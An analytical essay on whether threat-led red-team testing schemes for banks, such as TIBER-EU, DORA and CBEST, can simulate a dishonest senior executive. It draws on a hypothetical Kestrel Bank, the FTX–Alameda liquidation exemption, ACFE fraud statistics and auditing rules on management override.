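Scenario-X also removes only the need for threat intelligence. The plan of attack must still name the simulated attacker, the target system and the flags, and the contract still bans threats and bribes. The rule on leg-ups also remains, and it causes more problems for a leader scenario than the requirement for evidence.

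### Why leg-ups can't supply a leader's power

The ECB advises against giving testers the flags or switching off security controls for them. Both limits make sense when the testers imitate outsiders. If the control team gave Kestrel's testers their flag, the power to create and release a payment, they could release one in the first minute, and the bank would not learn whether a gang could have got that far. The bank also couldn't test its alarms if the control team switched them off.

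As a general principle, the ECB says testers should receive only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical limits. DNB advises the same caution so that nobody can later claim the bank manipulated the test by giving away something a real attacker could never have had.

An executive may already have what these limits keep from testers. The finance chief can approve large payments and get a clerk to create one, so together they already hold the flag. She can also tell an administrator to stop keeping a log, which disables a control. To imitate her faithfully, the control team would have to start by giving testers the flag, switching off a control, or both, and the ECB tells control teams not to give that help.

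A test designer could avoid part of this problem by choosing a different flag. Kestrel might define success as a payment to an unapproved supplier that nobody questions for four weeks. The testers would then start with the power to approve payments and still have something to achieve. The control team sets the flags with the test manager's agreement, and both must agree to any later revision, so this requires no change to the framework.

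Disabled controls need a different solution. The ECB's limit applies to the help the control team gives the testers, not to the testers' own attempts to get past a control. So the control team must not switch off the log for the testers, but someone with the finance chief's authority could ask the administrator to do it. The testers would report a missing log as a finding if he agreed. They would also report it, as a good result, if he asked for the request in writing and told the security chief. The request would have to come from someone whose authority the administrator believes in, and the control team and the test manager would need to approve the arrangement in advance.

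The structure of the attack also suggests that the ECB had outsiders in mind. The testers must plan their time around three phases: getting into the systems, moving through them, and carrying out the final act before withdrawing. The finance chief already has access. If she acts through the clerk, she doesn't move through any system either, and the whole attack may be one telephone call. That would look odd beside the other scenarios in a test that runs for months. The test manager might accept it as part of a longer scenario, such as one in which she repeats the fraud in larger amounts until someone objects.

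If none of this succeeds, the bank can still discuss the scenario after the attack. The ECB asks the testers and the blue team to hold a joint exercise, called *purple teaming*, in the closing phase. They can use it to discuss alternative scenarios and matters they couldn't test, perhaps round a table. Kestrel could ask its payments staff what they would do if the finance chief told them to pay an invoice without a contract. This is cheap and safe, but it measures what people say they would do. A clerk who would obey at his desk may well say in a meeting that he would refuse, particularly if his manager is in the room.

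### What CBEST means by "highly privileged"

The British guide goes further than the European one by mentioning insiders. In the foreword to the 2024 edition, the Bank of England commends simulating "highly privileged internal attackers, such as malicious insiders and/or supply chain attacks". At first sight, that phrase could describe a chief executive.

In computer security, however, *privilege* usually means what an account is allowed to do, so a junior administrator can have much more of it than a chief executive.

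Two details in the foreword suggest that the Bank is using the word in this technical sense. One is that the foreword groups malicious insiders with supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker comes in through a supplier. A supplier whose software runs on a bank's servers can have a great deal of access, but it has no rank and can't promote or dismiss anyone, so access is the only privilege it shares with a malicious insider.

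The other is the Bank's reason for these scenarios. They let a firm test the controls within its network rather than those at its edge, where more of the defences may be. This is a good reason to play an administrator, who starts behind the outer defences and has to get past the inner ones. It has little to do with an order from the finance chief to a clerk, because the clerk's payment passes through the network as it should. A review of CBEST tests by the Bank of England (2023) gives the same reason in almost the same words, and counts insiders among the three main types of attacker in its scenarios.

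The broader reading is possible, since nothing in the wording excludes a leader. CBEST mimics attacks on the people and processes behind important services as well as on their technology, and a malicious insider in the ordinary sense can hold any job. A firm that wanted to simulate a malicious leader could cite the foreword, and a regulator would find it awkward to argue that the passage covers every insider except the most powerful. But a firm could also follow the Bank's recommendation by simulating a rogue administrator, without considering its leaders.

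The firm would also need evidence. The Bank of England describes a "golden thread" that links each test to real threats and to the effect on the wider economy. The intelligence company must produce evidence-based profiles of "cyber threat actors" that might reasonably be expected to target the firm. As in TIBER-EU, that phrase fits a gang better than a colleague. A generic profile based on cases elsewhere would be the most promising way to include a senior leader. Another obstacle is that the firm itself must approve the scenarios.

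CBEST does offer a way to include a leader without accusing anyone of greed. According to the Bank of England, scenarios sometimes combine attackers, such as criminals who blackmail a member of staff. That member of staff could be the finance chief. The criminal gang would then supply the motive and the evidence, and testers would examine what happens when she gives the order. Kestrel's clerk would face the same decision whether the finance chief acted out of greed or under blackmail. The blackmail would have to be fictional, since no tester could really threaten her.

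### Related schemes in Europe and elsewhere

In the technical standard for DORA's tests, the European Commission requires the intelligence firm to identify relevant threat actors and probable scenarios, but the opening recitals don't mention leaders or any other type of attacker. Firms may use TIBER-EU as far as it is consistent with the law, so a leader scenario would face broadly the same conditions in a compulsory test as in a voluntary one.

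The Dutch guide, which DNB wrote before the ECB's 2025 revision, is stricter. It states that a test emulates "high level threat groups only", meaning organised criminals, nation states and groups that act for them. An executive who steals for herself fits none of these categories. The guide has its own scenario-X, which the bank and the test manager settle after the sixth week of testing. It allows a great deal of creativity in how the testers reach a critical function, but the aim is still to anticipate advanced attacks.

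DNB also prohibits testers from using real people's names or other identifying information. A tester therefore couldn't telephone Kestrel's clerk in the name of the actual finance chief, and a call from an invented one would not fool him for long. The rule protects people from misuse of their names, but it also prevents the simplest test of how far staff obey a caller who seems to be a senior executive. DNB treats the European framework as the leading text, so the stricter Dutch wording may not bind newer tests in the Netherlands.

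In 2024 Britain added a second scheme, STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response for the Finance Sector), which the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) presents as a companion to CBEST that brings similar testing to more firms. CREST, the accreditation body, describes guidance for testing financial institutions that requires at least two scenarios, which must represent the threats and be in proportion to the services under test. A bank that runs only two scenarios would have to use one of them for a dishonest leader, so it is likely to choose a criminal gang and a state instead.

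Financial authorities and industry bodies in Asia and Australia have similar schemes. Hong Kong has iCAST (Intelligence-led Cyber Attack Simulation Testing), Australia has CORIE (Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises), and Singapore's banking association has published guidelines for Adversarial Attack Simulation Exercises (AASE). Wherever intelligence guides the choice of attacker, someone has to show that a dishonest leader is a likely one, and evidence of intent poses the same difficulty in these schemes as in Europe. Their names don't show whether they count insiders as attackers, and even a scheme that does may not specify the insider's rank, as is the case with CBEST.

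The table compares the schemes whose position on attackers is clearest. "Possible" means that the rules allow a scenario with a senior leader as the attacker, whether or not anyone has run one.

| Scheme | Does it name insiders as attackers? | Does it name their seniority? | Does it require a leader scenario? | Is a leader scenario possible or barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIBER-EU (2025) | No, although a profile may describe an individual or a generic class | No | No | Possible, with evidence or as scenario-X; the leg-up rule limits how closely testers can copy a leader's powers |
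| DORA's technical standard (2025) | Not in its recitals | Not in its recitals | No | Possible on much the same terms as in TIBER-EU |
| TIBER-NL (guide from before the 2025 revision) | No, only criminal and state groups | No | No | Barred on a plain reading |
| CBEST (2024) | Yes, "malicious insiders" | No, and "highly privileged" most likely refers to technical access | No | Possible, with evidence and the firm's approval |

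## Which insiders have red teams played in practice, and how senior were they?

The schemes' rules leave some room for testers to play a dishonest leader, but the public record doesn't show that any have done so. British testers have often played malicious insiders, but the regulators don't say how senior those insiders were. No director, chief executive or security chief appears as the adversary in the Bank of England's reports on CBEST from 2023 to 2025, in the fullest Dutch and Finnish accounts of TIBER tests, or in the American red-team reports described below. These official publications don't cover the drills and discussion exercises that companies run privately.

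### Four years of CBEST findings

Each year the UK regulators publish the common findings from the latest round of CBEST tests. The Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023), a letter to the senior manager responsible for cyber security at each firm, draws on more than 350 findings from tests of 14 firms. The letter itself doesn't name the attackers that the testers played.

The next report was the first that the regulators published in full, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Cyber resilience good practice for firms*. The law firm Linklaters wrote in *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) that only participating firms had received the earlier results. That slightly overstates the secrecy, because the regulators had prepared a version of the 2022 letter for their website. Still, outsiders had very little to read from CBEST's first eight years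 or so.

The Bank of England's 2023 report is also the first of these to name the types of attacker that testers played, which were states, organised criminals and insiders. It lists five motives for them: financial gain, stealing information, disrupting operations, damaging a reputation and stealing personal data. It doesn't match motives to attackers, so it's unclear whether the insiders were mostly thieves or people with a grudge. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) names the same three types and adds that attackers seeking disruption or money were the most common. Neither report gives the number of tests.

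The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which covers 13 assessments, lists insiders among the attackers that testers played most often. It names malicious insider activity, attacks through suppliers and the deception of staff as the three most frequent kinds of scenario. It describes insiders as "trusted colleagues or collaborators" who may be negligent, coerced or deliberately malicious, and who are dangerous because they have privileged access and are hard to detect early.

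That description fits both a chief executive and a contractor who maintains the printers. Although its heading is "Malicious insiders", it also includes careless people, so some of the insiders in the 13 assessments may have been staff who made a mistake that a criminal exploited. The regulators don't say how many assessments included an insider of any kind.

| Findings | Number tested | Attackers named | What the regulators say about insiders | Insider's rank |
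|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 firms | None in the letter | Nothing in the letter | Not given |
| 2023 | Not given | States, organised criminals, insiders | Useful for testing controls inside the network; criminals sometimes blackmail staff | Not given |
| 2024 | Not given | States, organised criminals, insiders | Among the attackers simulated | Not given |
| 2025 | 13 assessments | States, organised criminals and malicious insiders, as the most used | Negligent, coerced or malicious; privileged access; hard to detect early | Not given |

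The weaknesses that testers exploited are indirect evidence of how senior the insiders they played were. In 2025 the regulators counted 469 successful tactics and, for the first time, described the common ones using MITRE's catalogue. Testers found passwords on shared drives, used administrators' credentials, and moved between machines with ordinary remote-access tools. Staff fell for deceptive emails and kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks barely checked who was calling.

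All of these help someone who lacks access or is pretending to be someone else. The regulators don't report whether anyone refused an improper order from a real superior or questioned a payment that a senior person wanted. If many of the 13 assessments had featured a dishonest leader, such findings would probably have appeared. But the regulators combine the results of all scenarios, most of which may have involved outsiders, so a single test with a dishonest leader could easily have gone unnoticed.

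### Where a simulated insider starts

The regulators also don't say what access their simulated insiders had. Testers usually start with either an ordinary employee's access or an administrator's, the two starting points in NIST's guidance.

For the employee's version, Kestrel's control team would give the testers a payments clerk's login and a laptop set up like the clerk's, so they would not need to trick anyone into letting them in. The testers would first check what the account can already open, then search shared folders for passwords, try to gain more rights, and try to move towards the payment system. This would show whether a clerk's account has more access than the job requires, whether the separation between networks holds, and whether security staff notice when a clerk's laptop starts contacting servers it has never contacted.

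CBEST tests have often found weaknesses that a clerk could use to get far more access than the job requires. In 2025, for example, the Bank of England reported overly permissive access and passwords in open file shares.

If the testers instead start with an administrator's account, they have most of the access they need, and the test measures how much one trusted technician can do alone. At Kestrel, the testers might copy the customer database, create a second account in a false name and delete the record of both. They would learn whether any of these steps needs a second person's approval, and whether someone outside the administrator's team keeps a copy of the logs. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the UK regulators, recommends in the 2025 report that organisations detect any change to a log, including a deletion, and trace it to a person. Tracing it is difficult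 if several administrators share one account, a weakness listed in the Bank of England's 2024 report.

Both starting points give the testers access but little or no authority. The control team could also start them with the finance chief's own laptop and login. They could then read her mail and approve payments up to her limit, but they still couldn't give the clerk a genuine order.

Testers who start inside the network also aren't necessarily playing an insider. In the lecture *DORA and TLPT testing*, Buuri (2026), a Bank of Finland official, explains that testers commonly begin with access already in place because breaking in might expose the test. In one of his examples, an attacker has planted a remote-control program on an IT consultant's computer. The testers could start with that consultant's access, but they would be playing an outsider, with the consultant as a victim. A count of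 these assumed-breach tests, even if a central bank published one, would therefore overstate how often testers played a dishonest employee.

Buuri also mentions that financial firms control accounts so strictly that a control team often struggles to create one for the testers with suitable permissions. The people who set up the account aren't supposed to know about the test. A clerk's account can pass as a new recruit's, but one with a finance chief's approval rights would be much harder to explain to them.

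### Accounts of TIBER tests

Central banks that run TIBER programmes describe the process in detail but the attackers only in general terms. In a diagram of who attacks financial firms, Buuri ranks attackers by skill, with automated attacks lowest, then opportunists and activists, then organised crime, and nation states at the top. He does not include insiders. His current scenario ideas are a break-in through an IT supplier, sabotaged open-source software, an unknown flaw in remote-access software and a physical break-in. In all of them, the attacker has to get in first.

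The Dutch accounts are similar. In *We always work with code names*, an interview by the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), the DNB test manager Rob Wassink says that each test has three attack scenarios and that his team watches hacking groups from organised crime and groups that work for foreign governments. In Denmark, Danmarks Nationalbank (2021) also gives organised criminal hackers as its example of the attackers that testers simulate.

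This focus begins with the selection of institutions to test, before anyone chooses a scenario. *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?*, by De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank, recommends the tests for institutions of a certain size or importance, or with something especially valuable to protect. The most skilful attackers, it says, would generally be less interested in the others. That makes sense for foreign hackers, who can choose among thousands of targets, but a dishonest finance chief's target is the company she works for, which may be quite small.

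Leaders appear in these accounts on the defenders' side. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) describes the first Dutch tests, which began with a pilot round in 2017. The small group that ran a test inside an institution typically consisted of the security chief, an expert and a board member. With that membership, any proposal to simulate theft by the security chief would have gone to the security chief.

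Wassink describes a test that did examine leaders' decisions. Testers got into a large financial institution and reached the point where they could have encrypted all its data and demanded a ransom. Paying would fund criminals, while refusing might stop the institution's services for a long time. The testers put the choice to the institution's leaders and showed them how quickly they would have to decide. Wassink says the exercise made an impression, and the lesson was to settle such questions before an attack. The exercise tested the leaders' judgment under outside pressure. Nobody asked what would happen if one of them were working with the attackers, although the exercise would have suited that question well.

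### American government red teams

In the United States, CISA runs red-team assessments of government bodies and of companies that operate essential services, and publishes detailed reports on a few of them. These reports describe single exercises, whereas the British reports combine many.

In February 2023 CISA described an assessment of a large critical-infrastructure organisation. The testers sent carefully targeted emails to employees and took over workstations at two sites. They then moved through the network undetected, even when they tried to provoke a response from the defenders. In July 2024 CISA reported on a test of a federal agency, where the testers got in through an unpatched web server and later used a deceptive email to enter the agency's Windows network. In a test of another critical-infrastructure organisation, reported in November 2024, the testers got in through a *web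 shell*, a hidden program for controlling a server remotely, which another company had left behind after an earlier security assessment.

In all three exercises the testers started outside the organisation. They deceived employees or took over machines, then used that access to work their way up to administrator privileges. Nobody played a dishonest insider. Managers were involved because some of them knew about the test and because they had to pay for the repairs afterwards.

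Three reports are a small sample, and CISA chooses them for the lessons they offer other defenders. Thousands of organisations can use a report about an unpatched server to fix their own systems. A test of whether one agency's staff would disobey its director would be harder to turn into general advice and much more embarrassing for the agency, so CISA might well not publish it.

### How much the silence shows

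Most of what testers and central banks learn from these tests never reaches the public. Hielkema and Kleijmeer write that Dutch institutions exchanged lessons in strictly confidential meetings of small groups of experts, who decided during the meeting what to share. People were willing to talk partly because they spoke in person rather than in writing. Danmarks Nationalbank shared its early experience with senior managers from the participating institutions. In Belgium, lessons are shared in a workshop at the end of each test, a national committee and an international group of TIBER authorities, according to the National Bank of Belgium (2023).

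Wassink's team at DNB works in a separate room and doesn't pass test results to DNB's supervisors, so the tested institution has to report them itself. The secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how testers reached a bank's payment system would help thieves.

Many tests are unpublished. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, says more than 20 German financial institutions have taken voluntary tests since 2020. At three scenarios each, that would be over 60 simulated attacks in one country, and a few of them could have featured a dishonest director without this appearing in print.

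If leader tests are rarely made public, the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one European bank has run such a test, and that a single test would have a 10% chance of appearing in the published accounts. Finding no such test there should lower the estimate only to about 28% (0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7)). These numbers are invented, but the estimate would fall only slightly for any low chance of publication.

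The silence is better evidence against such tests being common. If a quarter of all CBEST tests involved a dishonest leader, the regulators would have had several chances to mention it in their reports, which go into detail about helpdesks and spreadsheets. They would also have had good reason to, because other firms would want to know how often staff obeyed. If a common practice would have a 60% chance of leaving a trace, the same calculation lowers the probability that the practice is common from 30% to about 15%.

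Institutions also have reasons to keep the results of a leader test especially quiet. If Kestrel ran one and its clerk paid the false invoice, the bank would have to explain to its supervisor, and perhaps its auditors, why nobody had stopped the finance chief. Even if the clerk refused, publishing the result would show customers that the bank had thought it worth checking whether its finance chief could steal from it.

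## Why is a dishonest executive harder to imitate than a stolen executive account?

A red team already has the skills to imitate a thief who has taken over the finance chief's account. It needs her password, her laptop or a good copy of her voice. To imitate a dishonest finance chief, the testers would need a real order from her, or at least from someone with similar power over the staff. Most of the alarms at Kestrel Bank work only against the thief.

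### The two attacks side by side

Suppose that both attackers want Kestrel to pay a €200,000 invoice from a consulting firm that has done no work.

| Stage | Thief with the finance chief's account | Dishonest finance chief |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Logs in from an unfamiliar device or place, perhaps at night | Logs in from her own laptop at her usual time |
| Learning how payments work | Searches her mailbox and opens folders she rarely uses | Already knows |
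| Getting the invoice paid | Emails the clerk and hopes he doesn't call back | Tells the clerk, and confirms if he calls |
| Meeting a rule that blocks the payment | Forges a contract or looks for a way round | Grants an exception |
| Facing questions | Loses the account once security staff reach its owner | Answers the questions herself, or has someone's manager drop them |

A test that imitates a stolen account gives the blue team something to find at almost every stage. Security software can learn an account's usual hours, devices and download volume, and raise an alert when these change. A thief using the finance chief's account tends to trigger alerts because he doesn't know her habits. A finance chief who is herself dishonest triggers none, because the software compares her activity with her own past activity. If she was already stealing when the bank installed the software, it treats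 her false invoices as normal.

Exceptions are harder still to test. Say Kestrel's payment system blocks anything above €50,000 that has no contract number. A thief must invent a number, which someone could check, but the finance chief can exempt the consulting firm and give a reason, such as urgent work for the regulator. The payment then complies with the rules, so the system makes it without an alert. A tester using her account might be able to grant the same exemption, but the real finance chief may also be the person who reviews the list of exemptions every quarter.

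The investigation also differs, because an executive whose account was stolen is the best witness and wants the truth to come out. If she made the fraudulent payment herself, the analyst who notices it has to take his doubts up a chain of managers, and she may be at the top of it.

### The order that exempted Alameda Research

In one American court case, an executive's exception was written into software. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, from 2019 until it collapsed in November 2022. He also had a great deal of control over Alameda Research, a trading firm that became FTX's largest customer, according to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, a case summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute.

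FTX let customers trade with borrowed money and limited the risk through *automatic liquidation*. Suppose a customer puts up $20, borrows $80 and buys $100 of bitcoin. If the bitcoin falls to $85, she has only $5 of her own left, so the system sells it before the losses reach the money she borrowed.

Alameda didn't face this rule. The *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes Alameda's privileges. FTX's code exempted Alameda from liquidation, and a setting called the "allow negative flag" let it trade without having the assets in its account. When Alameda once reached its borrowing limit, executives raised it to what the CFTC believed was many tens of billions of dollars. Since Alameda could also withdraw what it borrowed, it could take other customers' money out of the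 exchange. By about mid-2022, FTX's own ledgers showed that Alameda owed roughly $8 billion, more than all the revenue FTX had ever earned.

The CFTC alleged that Bankman-Fried gave the orders. It said that Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and others did the programming, and that an executive it didn't name implemented the flag with Wang's knowledge. Reuters later reviewed the code. According to the Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022), changes from August 2020 included a comment by chief engineer Nishad Singh warning colleagues not to liquidate Alameda, and only Singh, Bankman-Fried and a few other top executives knew about the exemption.

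These details have different legal standing. Wang accepted a judgment on liability two days after the CFTC filed its complaint, and Singh accepted one in April 2023, as a later CFTC court order records. Bankman-Fried denied stealing, but a jury convicted him in 2023 of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Three former deputies testified that he directed them to use customers' money to cover Alameda's losses, according to The Straits Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. An appeal court upheld the conviction in June 2026 and called the evidence "conservatively stated, robust". The jury did not have to decide who wrote which line of code, so that detail rests on the CFTC's allegations and Reuters' reporting.

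In an assumed-breach test at FTX, testers might have started with an ordinary developer's laptop and tried to change the exchange's code, raise an account's borrowing limit or move customers' coins. They would have learned whether a developer could release a change without a second person's review, and whether anyone would notice. But the change that did the damage came from people who were entitled to make changes. If FTX required a second reviewer, Wang and Singh were the obvious people to do the review.

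The testers might even have found the exemption, because a tester with access to the code could have read the comment that Reuters later read. It would have looked like a business decision, because Alameda was a *market maker*, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade, and an exchange might well give such a firm special terms. A careful tester would have asked the chief technology officer, Wang, who already knew about it.

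A test of the order would have started with an engineer receiving an instruction from the top to exempt one customer from liquidation. The testers would have recorded whether the engineer asked for a written reason, whether the release process needed approval from a risk officer outside the chief executive's control, and whether anyone compared customers' limits with a list of approved exceptions. They could have done this harmlessly with a dummy customer on a copy of the system. A good result would have been a refusal or a report to someone independent, such as a director or the company's lawyers.

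Even that test could have given FTX a falsely reassuring result. Bankman-Fried didn't ask an engineer at random. Wang owned 10% of Alameda, and the CFTC says only a small circle of insiders knew where the money went. A test measures how the average employee responds, but a dishonest executive needs only one or two people to go along. If each of ten engineers had an independent 20% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Each refusal creates a witness, so an executive should be cautious about asking around, but someone who knows the staff well can guess whom to ask first.

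Rules that require two people's approval have the same weakness. In August 2021 an FTX affiliate adopted a policy that customers' money must be kept apart from the company's. It also required two directors, or one director and a senior manager, to sign for customer accounts. A second signature is a strong defence against a thief with one stolen login, but it does much less when one signatory can choose or persuade the other.

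### What gets in the testers' way

Suppose Kestrel still wants to test its finance chief's orders. As a senior leader, she may well know that a test is coming, and if she does, the test can't catch her in a fraud of her own.

If the chair of the board's audit committee commissions the test without telling the finance chief, someone else has to give the order in her name, and the bank is again testing whether the clerk can spot an impostor. Involving her gives the testers real authority but loses the element of surprise. A partial solution is to have another leader whom the clerk must obey, such as the deputy finance chief, give the order without the finance chief knowing about the test. The deputy would then have to keep it secret from his boss for some weeks, which not every deputy will agree to.

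Testers also can't copy the pressure a dishonest executive can put on staff. The law and their contracts keep them from threatening or bribing anyone, so the deputy can tell the clerk that the payment is urgent but can't hint that refusing will affect his next appraisal. If the clerk pays after a polite request, the bank has a solid finding, since he would presumably have paid under threat too. A refusal is weaker evidence, because he has only refused someone who couldn't punish him. Kestrel should therefore treat the share of staff who obey in the test as the minimum share who would obey a dishonest executive.

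An improper order also looks like ordinary work. Finance chiefs often ask for urgent payments and are nearly always honest. Suppose Kestrel's leaders make 2,000 such requests a year and two are fraudulent. If staff challenge 90% of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the honest ones, they will challenge about 1.8 frauds and 100 honest requests. Fewer than 2% of the challenges will be justified, and a clerk may understandably give up after annoying a senior person more than fifty times for each theft he stops.

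So the testers can't simply have the deputy ask for a payment and then blame the clerk for making it. The order has to break a written rule that the clerk knows, for instance that no one pays a new supplier without a contract. The clerk should then refuse, and if the clerk pays, the bank's controls have failed. But the test leaves out the cleverer executive, who would supply a contract.

Finally, it is harder to decide who should receive the findings. In an ordinary red-team exercise they can go to the executives, who want the hackers kept out. But a report that the payments desk obeys improper orders from the finance chief would normally go to the finance chief, who runs the desk and controls the budget for fixing it. An honest chief would be alarmed and fix the problem, but a dishonest one would learn which clerks carry out improper orders.

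Staff who notice a real fraud have a similar problem. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), whistleblowers who went to a person rather than a hotline most often chose their direct supervisor, in 32% of cases. Once investigators had identified the fraudster, owners and executives lost their jobs in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for ordinary employees, and 12% of them received no internal punishment, compared with 2%. Part of that gap may exist because owners are unlikely to dismiss themselves.

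Kestrel's testers should report to the audit committee before any executive sees the results, and they should leave out the clerk's name. This would have been harder at FTX, where Bankman-Fried was both majority owner and chief executive, so any committee would have depended on him.

### How common and how costly executive fraud is

Even if all of this is right, a sceptic could say the test isn't worth running because few executives steal. The best-known figures come from ACFE, whose latest survey covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories.

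| Perpetrator | Share of all cases | Median loss | Median duration | Share of banking and finance cases | Median loss in banking and finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 59% | $64,000 |
| Managers | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 29% | $160,000 |
| Owners and executives | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 9% | $1.4 million |

The sceptic has a good case, especially for banks. Employees and managers below executive rank committed 88% of the frauds in banking and finance. A loss of $1.4 million is small for a large bank, while an attack that stops its payments for a week could harm the whole economy. A bank that tests three scenarios every three years has to drop one about a criminal gang or a hostile state to make room for one about a dishonest finance chief.

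Executives cause far more damage per case. In 100 typical cases from banking and finance, nine executives taking $1.4 million each would take $12.6 million in total, while the 29 managers and 59 employees would together take about $8.4 million. This estimate is crude because it uses medians, which don't add up to total losses, and a few enormous frauds could change the result. Executives are also a small part of any workforce, so 9% of cases is probably well above their share of the staff.

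These figures have serious limits:

- ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had recently handled, which probably overstates the executives' share, since their frauds are larger.
- It counted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who did it. That probably understates the executives' share if powerful people are better at avoiding investigation.
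- The survey was voluntary, and only 2,402 of 10,276 responses were usable.
- The top category combines executives with owners, so it includes people running small firms that no regulator would ever choose for a threat-led test.
- Nine per cent of 439 cases in banking and finance is only about 40 people.
- ACFE counts only fraud against the perpetrator's own employer, so a leader who hides a dangerous fault from the public to protect profits doesn't appear at all.

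Some of the survey's errors overstate executive fraud and others understate it, so nobody can tell from the survey how many executives are dishonest. It supports the modest claim that executive fraud makes up a minority of known cases but lasts longer and costs more than other fraud. That is a weak basis for making every bank test its leaders every three years, but a reasonable one for trying an inexpensive test at a bank that has never looked into the risk.

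### Would audits and whistleblowers do better?

Another objection is that companies already have better tools. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Victims with a formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud in 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. An auditor can also review years of real payments, which is more evidence than a tester gets from one clerk's behavior on one day. If Kestrel had no hotline, it should set one up before paying anyone to imitate its finance chief.

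FTX also offers some support for this view. In 2021 its American arm bought a derivatives company that the CFTC regulated. Although the same man headed both businesses, the CFTC says that, as far as it knew, the derivatives company kept separate bank accounts and handled its customers' money properly. That makes ordinary regulation look valuable, but the CFTC was describing a firm it supervised, and the firm had joined the group only about a year before the collapse.

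Still, most of the organisations in ACFE's survey had these tools when someone defrauded them. 73% had a hotline, 80% had an internal audit department and 83% had external audits of their accounts. Frauds by owners and executives nonetheless ran for a median of 23 months. This doesn't prove that the tools are weak, because the survey leaves out every organisation where they deterred the fraud. But it does show that having a hotline doesn't ensure that staff will use it against the finance chief. A test of the order can check whether a clerk who receives an improper instruction calls the hotline, and whether the call reaches someone who doesn't work for the finance chief.

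### The cost of deceiving staff

Testers should worry most about the objection that these tests damage trust. By taking a job at the bank, Kestrel's clerk didn't agree to have his boss lie to him as an experiment. If he pays the false invoice, he will learn that his employer set a trap and he fell into it. If he refuses, he may spend several anxious days believing he has made a powerful enemy. Afterwards he may doubt genuine orders, including in a crisis when the bank needs him to act quickly. The next time he sees something suspicious, he may assume it is another test and not report it.

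Ordinary red-team exercises already deceive staff by email, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. An employee who falls for a test order learns to distrust his manager, which is more personal and probably more harmful than the distrust of strangers he would learn from a fake email.

Kestrel could reduce the harm by telling the clerk the truth the same day and by announcing in advance that staff may receive a test instruction that breaks the payment rules, that refusing is always the right answer, and that nobody will see individual results. The announcement would make the test less realistic, because staff would be more alert than usual. But it would also give the clerk a safe excuse to challenge a real order, since he could say he thought it was the test, so some of the benefit might come from the announcement alone. Whether the benefit outweighs the lost trust probably depends on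 how staff already feel about their managers. A bank where people are frightened of the finance chief would learn the most from the test, but the test could also do the most damage there.

### Do administrator scenarios already cover it?

The last objection is technical. An executive who wants to change a system usually has to get someone with access to do it. If testers who start with an administrator's account can't delete a log without setting off an alarm, then an administrator acting on the finance chief's orders can't either. One scenario therefore covers both cases, costs less than two, and doesn't require anyone to lie about having orders from their boss.

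This is largely right about controls that work regardless of who is asking. A copy of the logs that an outside company keeps will survive an order from the finance chief. A bank with limited money should test the administrator first, and it will learn something about its leaders from the results too.

An administrator scenario doesn't show whether controls that depend on a second person's judgment would stop a dishonest executive. The tester normally works alone and against his colleagues, so a second approver is an obstacle, but an executive can instruct both people. In ACFE's survey, 49% of frauds had two or more perpetrators, and the median loss rose from $55,000 for one person to $324,000 for three or more. ACFE doesn't report how often a boss recruited the others. At FTX, according to the regulator, the chief executive directed the people who controlled the code, so there was no unauthorised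 change for an alarm to detect.

A small addition to the administrator scenario would cover some of this gap. Once the testers have shown what the administrator's account can do alone, the deputy finance chief could ask a second administrator, who doesn't know about the test, to approve a change that breaks a written rule. If the account is blocked for lack of a second approval, and the second administrator then approves the change on the deputy's instruction, Kestrel will know that its two-person rule stops a rogue technician but not a dishonest executive.

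## How do other fields test for misconduct ordered from the top?

Kestrel's board could draw on other fields to design a test of its finance chief. Financial auditors look for signs of fraud by a company's own leaders every year, and American nuclear regulators require every power plant to be ready to defeat an attack that includes insiders. Two hospital studies, from 1966 and 1977, come closest to testing how people respond to an improper order. In both, nurses were told to give a patient too much of a drug.

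| Field | Who orders the test | Do the leaders know? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | The law, for most large companies; in the US, the board's audit committee hires the auditor of a listed company | Yes, but not which records the auditor will pick | Whether the accounts contain signs of fraud |
| Nuclear security exercise | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Yes, the plant gets notice | Whether guards stop an armed attack |
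| Hospital experiment | Researchers | Some hospital staff must have helped; the nurses did not know | Whether staff carry out a dangerous order |

### What auditors must do about management override

Kestrel's finance chief exempts her own consulting firm from the rule on contracts. Auditors would call this *management override*, which means that a leader bypasses controls that otherwise appear to work. The term also fits FTX, which exempted Alameda from its liquidation rule but still applied the rule to ordinary customers.

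In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2401* requires auditors of listed companies to treat leaders as unusually able to commit fraud, because leaders can manipulate the accounts themselves, order employees to do it or ask for their help. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 240 (ISA 240). According to Ciferi, which publishes guides for auditors, an auditor working under ISA 240 may document reasons why a company's revenue carries no special risk of fraud, but must assume a risk of management override at every company.

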